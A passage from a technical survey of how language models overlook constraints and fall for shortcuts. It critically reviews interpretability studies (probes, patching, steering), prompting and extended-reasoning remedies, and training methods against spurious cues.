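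The mathematics results are harder to interpret. With long reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original AIME problems and 30% of the changed ones. On MATH500, it solved 86% of the originals and 31% of the changed problems. The model may have seen the original problems and their answers in training, which would inflate its scores on them. The changed problems may also be harder or have wrong answer keys. GPT-4o-mini wrote the changes, o4-mini screened them, and a person reviewed those that passed. o4-mini solved only 19% of the changed AIME problems it had approved. Comparing the same model with and without long reasoning is safer, because the problems and answer key are the same.

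Input distrust can be reasonable, because a single changed word leaves real doubt about what the user meant. If a student sends a tutor a famous puzzle with one odd word that makes it trivial, the tutor might well suspect a typo, and the most helpful reply would mention the suspicion and answer both versions. Distrust is much harder to defend in one of the ReasoningTrap puzzles, where the prompt includes an explicit statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem and a model treats even this as a typo.

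Jang and colleagues tested this explanation by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. The best of three wordings raised accuracy from 30% to 43% on the changed AIME problems and from 31% to 41% on the changed MATH500 problems. Each figure has a margin of error of about six to eight points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even with the best wording, the model scored 30 points lower than on the original AIME problems and 45 points lower than on the original MATH500 problems. Correcting the user's supposed mistakes can therefore explain only part of the difference, unless the model kept doing so despite being told there were none.

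## Evidence from inside the model

The experiments so far compare a model's answers to different prompts, so they don't show how the model gets from the prompt to the answer. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can record and change the numbers it computes along the way.

### Probes, patching and steering

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates in two steps. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the list at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

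A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and uses it to answer a yes-or-no question about the prompt. Researchers fit the weights on some prompts and test them on others. High accuracy means the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it, so this evidence is only correlational.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt (the donor) and copy the activations at a chosen layer and token into a run on another prompt (the recipient). If the answer changes, the copied activations caused the change.

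Steering is also an intervention. It adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations. To get a direction for truth, for example, researchers can average the activations for statements the model classifies as true and subtract the average for those it classifies as false. Both interventions can show cause and effect, but they can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

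### Four claims about ignored constraints

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (August 2026), Li and colleagues argue that models represent constraints like the one in the car-wash question but often fail to apply them to the decision. They divide this idea into four claims and set a threshold for each in advance:

- Knowledge: a probe can tell whether the constraint applies.
- Symmetry: the probe is about equally accurate whether the constraint applies or not.
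- Routing: the probe's output predicts how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the shortcut.
- Repair: patching in activations from a prompt that states the constraint makes the correct answer more likely, without much effect on prompts where the constraint has been removed.

A model that passes every test except routing has the proposed bottleneck. Li and colleagues ran the tests on two open models, using 100 scenarios from CORE100, the forerunner of CORE-100:

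| | Threshold | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | at least 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Gap in probe accuracy between conditions | at most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Correlation of probe output with the answer | at least 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Patching: change in log-odds, constraint applies | above +1 | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Patching: change in log-odds, constraint removed | at most 1 either way | −0.84 | +0.03 |

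The paper gives the accuracy gap between the two conditions but not the accuracy in each. If overall accuracy stayed the same in the symmetry test, the probe was right about 94% to 95% of the time in both conditions for Qwen3-14B, and about 87% to 89% for GPT-OSS-20B.

By this definition, Qwen3-14B has the bottleneck. GPT-OSS-20B does not, because it also fails the repair test, but the paper still calls it the textbook case of a routing failure.

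### Knowledge of the constraint or of the topic

The probe has only two possible outputs, so equal accuracy in both conditions only shows that it doesn't favor one of them. It could be equally accurate without any information about the constraint. For example, if one prompt is about washing a car and the other is about buying a gift card at the car wash, a probe that detects the user's errand will separate them perfectly, even if the model never infers where the car has to be.

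Li and colleagues tested the probe on scenarios it had not seen in training, so it cannot have memorised particular errands. But the two kinds of prompt may differ in more general ways, such as length or phrasing. Li and colleagues report in the revised HOB paper that its paired prompts differed in length by an average of about ten words, and that only 4 of 100 pairs met the standards they later set for CORE-100. CORE100 seems to use mostly the same prompts as HOB, since all 14 models scored within 3.5 points of their HOB results in both conditions.

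The probe also reached 80% accuracy as early as layer 3 of Qwen3-14B and 82% by layer 2 of GPT-OSS-20B, which suggests that wording accounts for much of its success. A classifier given only the words of the prompt would show how much. A better test of knowledge would keep the topic fixed, for instance by applying the probe to prompts in which the user wants to wash a car that is already at the car wash.

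The routing test has a problem too. When the constraint is removed, the correct answer changes from "drive" to "walk". A perfect model would strongly favour the correct answer in both cases, while the probe's output would be high in one and low in the other. If the researchers pooled the two conditions, the correlation between the probe's output and the model's preference for the correct answer would be near zero even though the constraint fully determined the model's answer, so a low correlation is weak evidence of a routing failure. One layer of GPT-OSS-20B also narrowly passes the threshold, at 0.302.

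### What patching repaired

The patching result for Qwen3-14B is more impressive. On prompts where the constraint applied, patching raised the average log-odds of the correct answer from 1.40 to 7.78, or from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. On prompts without the constraint, it lowered the odds from about 5 to 1 to 2 to 1, which still favoured the correct answer on average. Li and colleagues describe this as restoring correct answers, but the average already favoured the correct answer before the patch, and they don't report how many answers changed.

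The patch also does not show that the model had inferred the constraint, because the copied activations came from a prompt that stated it. The activations were copied about two-thirds of the way through the network, where they may already have contained the answer "drive" instead of the reason for it.

If the patch had only copied the donor's answer, the model should have done worse on the constraint-removed prompts, but on average it barely did. This is the best evidence that the patch transferred something more specific. But some of HOB's paired prompts ask different questions, as with the gun safe and the desk lamp, so the donor's answer may have had little effect there because it wasn't one of the options. The paper mentions a control with shuffled donors, which could help settle this, but gives no results for it.

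The lack of any effect in GPT-OSS-20B is also ambiguous. This model answered correctly 94% of the time when a prompt stated the constraint, so the constraint does affect its answers somehow. Li and colleagues acknowledge that patching several layers at once might work where patching one did not. They also measured the answer words directly after the prompt, whereas GPT-OSS-20B normally writes out some reasoning first. Without the same measurement for the donor prompts, it is unclear whether the patch failed or there was little to transfer.

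The paper applies its explanation to seven other models that over-activate, but does not probe any of them. Its background on model behaviour comes from the first version of the HOB paper and includes a paired comparison that the revised version omits.

### The directions for "valid" and "true"

The content effect in syllogisms has a more direct internal explanation. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, first released in October 2025, covers ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether 1,280 syllogisms were valid and, separately, whether 1,056 statements like their conclusions were true. At each layer, the researchers calculated a direction for validity by subtracting the average activations before the answer "invalid" from those before "valid". They calculated a direction for plausibility in the same way, using the answers "false"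 and "true".

They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64. As a control, they compared the validity direction with the directions for harmlessness and for whether one category is broader than another, and those similarities were only between −0.17 and 0.13.

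Steering confirmed that the overlap affects answers. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where adding or subtracting the direction from one task reversed more than 75% of the answers in the other task.

The overlap may partly reflect the answer words themselves, since "valid" and "true" mean much the same in everyday speech. The researchers grouped the activations just before the answer by what the model was about to say. Steering worked only in later layers, as one would expect if the directions mainly encoded the next word. Having the models answer with arbitrary letters, whose meanings change from prompt to prompt, would help show how much of the overlap comes from the answer words.

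Greater similarity also predicted more bias. The study uses the directional measure of the content effect, which avoids the main flaw of the SemEval score. Each 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a content effect about 5.6 points larger, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 10 points. The 57 data points came from only ten models under different prompts.

When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step, its content effect fell from 34.8 to 9.6 points. Across the ten models, step-by-step prompts significantly reduced the bias but did not significantly change the similarity between the two directions. The closeness of the directions therefore does not explain why reasoning helps.

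The researchers also reduced the bias by steering. They took the average activations during the validity task, subtracted the average during the true-or-false task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at one layer. The content effect fell to 7.2 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 4.3 in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy rose by less than a point in Qwen2.5-32B. It reportedly rose from 86.5% to 96.7% in Qwen3-14B, but the 96.7% may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same figure for that model with step-by-step reasoning.

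This intervention adds the same numbers for every argument, which is different from separating the two directions. It may act like a stronger reminder to judge validity instead of truth. The researchers chose the layer by comparing results across layers, so the benefit might be smaller on new arguments.

### A circuit for syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced the computation in more detail, but they studied GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for "C" and "B".

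To find the relevant attention heads, they changed the second "B" to another letter, which breaks the argument, and patched activations back in from the intact version. The heads they found work roughly as follows:

1. Early heads favour "B", because it followed "All A are" in the first premise.
2. Other heads detect that "B" occurs twice.
3. A head in layer 11 suppresses "B".
4. Later heads carry "C" to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the preferred answer.

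The model corrects an initial tendency to repeat the first premise, and this process doesn't resemble a general rule of logic. To check that these heads form a circuit, the researchers replaced the output of selected heads with its average over many prompts, which removes prompt-specific information. Removing the circuit this way lowered performance, and keeping only the circuit was enough to restore it.

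The circuit was also necessary and sufficient for believable arguments in ordinary words. For unbelievable ones, such as an argument that all pilots are blond, it was necessary but not sufficient. Kim and colleagues conclude that attention heads carrying everyday knowledge contaminate the circuit.

The result does not fully support that conclusion. If other heads only pushed the model towards believable answers, removing them should have helped with unbelievable arguments. But the circuit did worse alone than as part of the full model, so some of the other heads must have been useful.

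A second test gives the idea better support. The argument's subject, such as "pilots", should not affect whether the model prefers "blond" to "people". Changing it lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.66 on average when the arguments used words, but did not lower it when they used letters. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.27, and the test does not show which attention heads cause it.

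GPT-2 Medium also had only 67% accuracy on this form of argument, where guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in some other models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In two Qwen models, suppression happened at a different token, so even small models do not all use the same circuit.

### Why a forbidden word comes out anyway

A strong association can also make a model break an explicit instruction. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each suggest a particular word, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. To measure the strength of each association, Rana first recorded the word's probability without the ban. The model used the banned word in 5% of its sampled answers when this probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

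This relationship supports theories in which stronger associations cause more errors. The revised HOB results are also consistent with these theories. On 19 scenarios with matched versions, average accuracy was 84% with a weak cue and 70% with a strong one. The original results had shown no steady trend.

To locate the failure, Rana converted the activations at each of the 28 layers into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Through layer 21, counting from 0, the forbidden word had almost no probability. In layers 22 to 27, its probability rose sharply and began to differ between successes and failures. For prompts with a strong prior, the word's final probability without the ban was about 93% in both groups. The ban reduced it to 22% in the successes but only to 86% in the failures. Some gap is inevitable because Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the word was still the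 model's top choice.

Most of the push towards the forbidden word came from the feed-forward networks. In the last layer, failures had a stronger push from these networks than successes did, and a weaker push against the word from attention.

Rana then patched activations from runs without the ban into runs with it, at the token just before the answer. In the successes, patching the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 38 percentage points. Some rise is unavoidable there, because copying the final activations reproduces the answer the model would give without the ban. The effects at earlier layers are more informative. Patching layer 24 or 25 raised the probability by only 2 to 7 points, so the last two layers must be able to apply most of the ban by themselves, using information from other tokens.

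In the failures, patching lowered the word's probability by up to 15 points, which suggests that the ban had made the word more likely. This is not typical of failures. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of all failures, compared with 13% of successes. The patching sample had equal numbers of prompts at each strength of prior, but 438 of the 624 failures in the full set had a strong prior, and in those the ban lowered the word's probability by 19 points on average.

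The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this cannot explain why it fails in some cases and succeeds in others. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Rana had not checked how common the signs of failure were among the successes. That version also contained errors in the patching and other measurements, and Rana reran every experiment to correct them.

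### How far this applies to larger models

None of these studies looked inside a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Developers keep the parameters of the leading commercial models secret, so outsiders cannot run the same tests on Claude, GPT or Gemini. Similar behaviour does not prove a shared mechanism, since even the two models in the constraint study responded differently to patching.

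Researchers also mostly measure the model just before it answers, often when it has done no reasoning. Large commercial models usually reason first, and the syllogism results show that reasoning can change the answers without changing the internal feature that seemed to explain them. Late-layer suppression in a model that must reply with one word may explain little about how a larger model overlooks a constraint over several paragraphs.

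The behavioural results suggest that probing for presence constraints specifically would be more useful, since these were the only constraints GPT-5.4 missed in CORE-100. The constraint study does not report its internal results by type, so high probe accuracy across all types could hide a failure to represent presence constraints.

Li and colleagues propose probing and patching on closely matched pairs, like those in CORE-100, as a next step. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout would be good candidates because their parameters are public and their selectivity on CORE-100 differs greatly. If the same probe worked equally well in both, their difference in selectivity would probably come from how they use the constraint. If it worked only in DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout might not be inferring the constraint.

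## Prompts and longer reasoning as remedies

People who use a commercial model cannot edit its activations, but they can change the prompt or let the model reason longer before it answers. Both remedies produced large gains in some tests and almost none in others. Much of this variation comes from how researchers built and scored the tests.

### A template that makes the model state the task

In February 2026, Jo ran a pilot with the car-wash question on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since superseded), with 20 trials per prompt. Jo had seen InterviewMate, an interview-coaching system, answer "drive" and wanted to know which part of its prompt was responsible.

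| Added to the question | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role (expert adviser) | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user | 30% |
| Role and STAR template | 85% |
| Role, template and facts | 95% |
| Role, template, facts and background notes | 100% |

Claude was told that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway, but it still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 trials. This suggests that it was relying on a shortcut rather than a sensible default.

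STAR stands for Situation, Task, Action and Result, a scheme that job candidates use to structure their answers. Jo's template makes the model fill in each heading in turn. This adds no facts about the case, but the model has to write down what the goal requires before it recommends anything. What the model has written affects the tokens that follow, so once Claude has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation.

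In all 17 successful trials with the template and role alone, the task line was mainly about the car, and in the three failures it was about the person. This fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't establish it, because a model that already leans towards "drive" may write a task line about the car for that reason. A better test would supply the task line in each wording and check whether the answer changes.

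The smaller gains in the table are weak evidence. Jo credits the facts with adding 10 points to the template's score and the notes with adding another 5, but the full rise from 85% to 100% is a difference of only three answers. If the two prompts were equally good, all three failures would occur under the same prompt 23% of the time. Driving was also the right answer in every trial, so a template that just made Claude favour driving would have scored equally well.

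### The same template inside a longer prompt

A month later, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the template on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a short prompt containing the template, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. With the same template inside InterviewMate's full prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 for one user profile and 6 times out of 20 for another.

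Jo blames the order of the reply, since reasoning that comes after an answer cannot improve it. The long prompt contains instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to give its conclusion first. In a separate manual test, one reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four STAR headings, noted that the car has to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

The order plausibly matters, but this experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The long prompt also casts the model as a job candidate and sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four headings. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, so the model seems to have skipped that reasoning. The results with the second profile fit Jo's explanation better, since seven replies mentioned the constraint and only two of those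 recommended driving. Keeping the long prompt and changing only the order would be a fairer test. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the newer model might have answered correctly anyway.

Having a model reason before it answers may not be enough either. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) examines the car-wash error in an open-weight model and argues that the answer can be settled before the model writes any reasoning, and that the reasoning then serves to justify it. Some replies mention that the car might already be parked near the car wash, then drop the idea. The paper calls its evidence from the model's activations preliminary.

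### Warning the model about impossible requests

Wu and colleagues tested three instructions on all 1,145 SaliTrap requests, each of which has an impossible premise. The first tells the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions meet the task's real-world requirements, and to stop if they don't. The second requires a one-sentence verdict on feasibility before anything else. The third only warns that the question may contain a hidden impossible premise.

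| | GLM-5.1: declined with a sound reason | GLM-5.1: never mentioned the problem | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: declined with a sound reason | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: never mentioned the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check the conditions | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Verdict first | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Warning | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

These gains are too large to be noise, although results vary between runs. Without instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not mention the problem in 43.0% of cases in this test and 51.8% in the main test, which used the same requests.

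The verdict-first instruction almost eliminated replies that ignored the problem, but 56% of GLM-5.1's replies and 67% of DeepSeek's still fell into other failing categories. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models gave the verdict as a formality and did not act on it. The grader may also have marked some brief verdicts as refusals without understanding, and the published results do not separate these cases. The first two instructions tell the model to stop if the premise fails, which the scoring rewards, so some of their benefit may come from telling the model what to do after it notices the problem.

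A greater weakness is that Wu and colleagues report no results for feasible requests. On a test made only of traps, a prompt that makes the model find a fatal flaw in every request would score well. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests have an impossible premise. The best instruction would let GLM-5.1 correctly decline about six more of them. If it also made the model reject 1% of the 980 feasible requests, about ten users would lose a useful answer. If both errors count equally, the instruction would do more harm than good once it made the model reject more than about 0.6% of feasible requests.

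### Prompts scored on pairs

CORE-100 can detect this kind of harm because each scenario has a version without the constraint. Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models and preregistered the 12 comparisons. The instructions told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps or resources. The table gives the change in selectivity.

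| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Half the changes in selectivity are negative. Only DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 was still significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by slightly more than 0.041, mainly because the model missed more constraints that applied.

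Under a fourth instruction, the model had to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the prompt was unavailable, then check whether its answer would still achieve the goal. Li and colleagues left this instruction out of the 12 comparisons because it hints at what the test measures. It raised over-activation in DeepSeek R1 from 0.12 to 0.43. Accuracy barely changed on prompts where the constraint applied, so an ordinary set of hard negatives would not have revealed the harm.

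A rise in the pooled score can hide a drop on the prompts that matter most. On HOB, the instruction to list conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's score over all 500 prompts from 51.2% to 57.8%, counting a prompt as correct only if all ten replies were right. But on the 142 prompts where a constraint applied, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, a loss of 14 prompts. On the 141 prompts from which the constraint had been removed, the score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%, a gain of 42 prompts. This gain is uncertain because HOB's grader was least reliable on those prompts.

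The answer format may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The CORE-100 format puts the chosen letter on the first line of the reply, so a model that hasn't reasoned beforehand must answer before it lists anything. GPT-5.4 missed about 8% of the prompts where the constraint applied, yet each of the four instructions raised its accuracy there by only 0.4 points. On HOB, where models could write freely, listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's score on such prompts from 71.8% to 82.4%. DeepSeek R1, the only model with a significant gain on CORE-100, reasons before it gives its visible answer. HOB also differs from CORE-100 in its questions and grading, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as repeating the CORE-100 trial with the letter on the last line.

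### More reasoning before the answer

Many models can reason at length without a special prompt, and users can often choose how much. Hu and colleagues compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting on Scientist QA, a test in which one fact rules out one of two similar scientists. For DeepSeek, these settings were its non-reasoning and reasoning modes.

| Model | Errors, lower setting | Errors, higher setting | Errors with both probes right, lower | Errors with both probes right, higher |
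|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 19.0% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 34.5% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Claude and DeepSeek improved greatly, GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, and Gemini did not improve. Gemini's errors rose from 73 to 92, an increase small enough that it could be chance.

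The last two columns cover only questions where the model answered both knowledge probes correctly. The large drops for Claude and DeepSeek suggest that reasoning helped them use facts they could already state. But the models also did better on the probes at the higher setting, so their right answers there probably included fewer lucky guesses, which may explain some of the drop.

Tang found smaller gains on BrainBench. Extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3% and GPT-5.4 from 70.7% to 74.0%, or nine and ten more correct answers, respectively, out of 300. Both models improved most on questions about what a speaker really means. On the category most like the car-wash question, GPT-5.4 gained 13.3 points and Claude lost 6.7.

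Tang calls the mixture of gains and losses an "overthinking paradox", because thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics by 26.7 points and Claude's score on the scope of words by 20. But each category has only 15 answers, so these drops amount to four answers and three, and Claude's loss on the car-wash category is one answer. With 20 categories and two models, a few drops of this size could easily occur by chance. Most models did worse on ReasoningTrap's altered puzzles when they reasoned at length, which is stronger evidence that reasoning can hurt.

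### When reasoning defends a wrong first answer

Longer reasoning can correct a shortcut only if the model abandons its first answer. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had two Qwen3 models answer questions directly and then again with full reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the test and the model. Some repetition is inevitable, because a hard question is hard both times and a multiple-choice test offers few wrong answers. The figures show how often reasoning failed to correct an error, but not that reasoning made the error more likely.

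The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, sometimes changed its answer partway through its reasoning. When asked to choose between its earlier and final answers without being told which was which, it picked the final one more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it picked that answer in 0% of cases on one test and 6.7% on another. Asking a model to review its own work may therefore do little once its reasoning has gone wrong.

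*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a factual question that gpt-oss-20b declined to answer with little reasoning because it was unsure. With more reasoning, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. The paper also reports that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. That difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because an answer that appears after the same number of words is a smaller percentage of the way through a longer chain.

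Comparing long and short chains can also mislead because a model's first answer may affect how long it reasons. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) finds that models reason for longer when their reasoning conflicts with their first impression, sometimes after they have already reached the right answer. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how a model's values affect its numerical estimates, longer reasoning from Claude Opus 4.7 was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But most models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavoured, so the first estimate may explain both the length and the lower bias. To measure the effect of reasoning, researchers have to set the amount of reasoning themselves, as Hu and colleagues did.

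*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) varied the length of reasoning and found tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned longer. The researchers designed these tasks to produce such failures, after existing tests had shown little sign of them. The results therefore show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

### Repeated answers and second opinions

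Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer is another popular remedy. Shen and Yao describe when it works with a quantity they call the truth margin:

truth margin = *p* − κ(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of a right answer, and κ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most common wrong one. More votes help if the margin is positive and hurt if it is negative. A question with two options has only one wrong answer, so κ is 1 and the margin is 2*p* − 1. If a model answers "drive" 70% of the time, the majority of 11 tries will be "drive" about 92% of the time. At 30%, the rate that Claude reached with only a role and facts about the user, the majority would be right just 8% of the time, so voting would make the shortcut's wrong answer more common.

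Shen and Yao propose asking other models instead. When a small Qwen3 model's intermediate and final answers differ, three other models answer the question without seeing either answer, and a vote decides. Over seven tests, this raised average accuracy by 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. The other models included much larger ones, so part of the gain may come from their greater ability. Different models also share many associations. All 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested failed on the same 207 SaliTrap requests (18% of the set), so a vote among them would not have helped on those requests.

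### Choosing a remedy and checking it

Stating a known constraint directly is more reliable than giving background facts, because the model still has to work out why the facts matter. In Jo's pilot, telling Claude where the car was did not reliably lead it to conclude that the car had to come along. When you can't foresee the constraint, it is reasonable to ask for the goal and its requirements before the answer, and to allow enough words for both. Extended thinking is also worth trying, but the Scientist QA results show that its benefit has to be measured for each model.

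Hu and colleagues suggest checking a model's answer against facts it gives in response to separate questions, and having the model reconsider or abstain if the two conflict. They have not tested this yet.

You can check a remedy using minimal pairs of realistic requests from your own field, one with the constraint and one without. This involves running the old and new prompts several times on both versions and recording the error rate for each version separately. In the CORE-100 trial, 100 pairs with seven replies per prompt left a margin of error of about 0.03 to 0.07 on most changes in selectivity, so a few dozen pairs will reveal only large effects.

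Listing conditions led GPT-5.4 to catch 0.4 points more of the constraints that applied, but also to act on 4.9 points more of those that didn't. If constraints applied half the time, listing conditions would be worthwhile only if missing a constraint did at least 12 times as much harm as applying one needlessly.

The check should use the full prompt that customers will get, and it should be repeated whenever the prompt or the model changes. When Jo found InterviewMate recommending "walk", its prompt still contained the STAR template, but by then it also contained dozens of lines about style, length and exact numbers.

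## Training changes: what reduces shortcuts and what creates them

Developers can also change the model itself, which a better prompt does not do, by choosing different training examples or changing how much each one counts. Researchers have tested such methods for years on cues specific to one dataset, such as the link between "not" and "contradiction". Much less is known about whether these methods help with questions like the car wash one.

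### Three ways to train against a cue

Counterfactually augmented data uses minimal pairs for training instead of testing. Someone edits a training example just enough to change the right answer, then adds the edited version to the training set. If "an amazing film" becomes "a dreadful film" and the rest of the review stays the same, the unchanged text no longer predicts the label, so a classifier has to use the word that changed.

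Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced training on edited examples in 2020, using film reviews and inference items. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, while classifiers trained on both did well on both. But later that year, Huang, Liu and Bowman found that models trained on the edited inference items generalised no better to other data than models trained on a similar number of ordinary items. In 2022, Joshi and He suggested that this happens because editors change only some of the features that matter, so a model trained on their edits may fail to learn the others.

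Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight to the kinds of examples on which the model does worst. Suppose a cue gives the right answer for 99% of the training examples, and the model's average loss, a measure of its error, is 0.1 on these and 1.5 on the exceptions. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which is currently 0.114, and the exceptions contribute only 0.015 of that. Group DRO starts with equal weights for the exceptions and the other examples. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η controls how much the weights change, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. With η = 1, the exceptions have 80% of the weight after one step.

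Group DRO requires someone to define the groups, and it works only while the model still makes errors on some of them. A large network can eventually fit almost every training example, including the exceptions, which leaves no worst group to emphasise. Sagawa and colleagues, who developed group DRO for neural networks, therefore combined it with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data.

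Developers can also add a penalty to the loss that grows when a specified cue changes the model's output, for example when a review gets a different score in capitals than in lower case. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses a consistency penalty in the safety training of reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In some runs, the penalty starts only on the second or third pass through the data, so the model can learn the task first.

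A penalty like this suits cues that should never matter, such as capital letters in a review. Distance usually matters to whether someone should walk, so a model trained to ignore it might answer the car-wash question correctly and then recommend driving to the café next door. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) avoids training by combining a model's predictions over several edits of a known cue, but it would have the same problem here. Averaging over distances from 50 metres to 10 kilometres could turn "walk" into "drive" for both the car wash and the café. Minimal pairs are more promising for such questions because they can show the model when distance should count and when it shouldn't.

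### A syllogism classifier trained on generated arguments

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* combines generated data with group DRO and a penalty. A program produced syllogisms based on all 256 possible forms, using nouns from real hierarchies (such as car, vehicle and artefact) for plausible ones, unrelated nouns for implausible ones, and meaningless symbols for others. For the main English subtask, this increased the number of examples from 960 to 23,524. The team then fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a small multilingual relative of BERT. The penalty discouraged differences in the model's confidence between plausible and implausible arguments, and between valid and invalid ones.

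The system scored 100% on three of the four subtasks, so its content effect there was necessarily zero. On the main subtask, however, plain fine-tuning on the generated data also scored 100%, so the extra training terms made no measurable difference. They seem to have mattered more on the subtask with 12 languages, where the penalty reduced errors from 17 to 2 out of 192. Adding examples from McCoy and colleagues' word-overlap test removed the last two.

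On the subtask that combined 12 languages with irrelevant premises, accuracy was 89.06% and the content effect was 2.89. According to the paper's table of results, these scores came from the team's best English model, applied to an English translation of the test. If so, a model that had made no errors on English arguments with irrelevant premises made 21 errors on translated ones. The model may have fitted the wording of its training templates, or the translation may have damaged some arguments. Checking the 21 errors by hand would help distinguish between these explanations.

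Within this format, the training does seem to have removed the belief bias. But the generated data covered every possible form of syllogism, so a model could succeed by learning to recognise the forms. Recognising forms is a valid way to sort syllogisms, not a shortcut, but it gives little reason to expect less bias on an argument with a different structure, such as a medical recommendation.

### High scores that may come from new shortcuts

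Fine-tuning can also raise a score by teaching a shortcut. CLadder is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models that had probably not seen its questions, as reported in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. The models initially scored 52% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. All four passed 80% after training on 2,000 questions and 94% after 16,000.

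A typical CLadder question describes which variables affect which, gives the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, and asks whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. The causal structure matters because a third variable might influence both the treatment and the outcome. But for two of the ten question types, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease is enough to get nearly every answer right. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, reached 87% across all ten types using only surface features of the text.

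So a fine-tuned model could score highly without any causal reasoning, but this doesn't prove that these four did. Clarke and colleagues note that the models improved at about the same rate even though they ranged from 3 to 32 billion parameters, which fits the shortcut explanation but is weak evidence for it. Their more direct tests used commercial models, which may have been trained on published CLadder data. Removing the causal structure and background conditions lowered five models' accuracy by at most 4.2 points. When the researchers also removed numbers needed to calculate the answer, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance.

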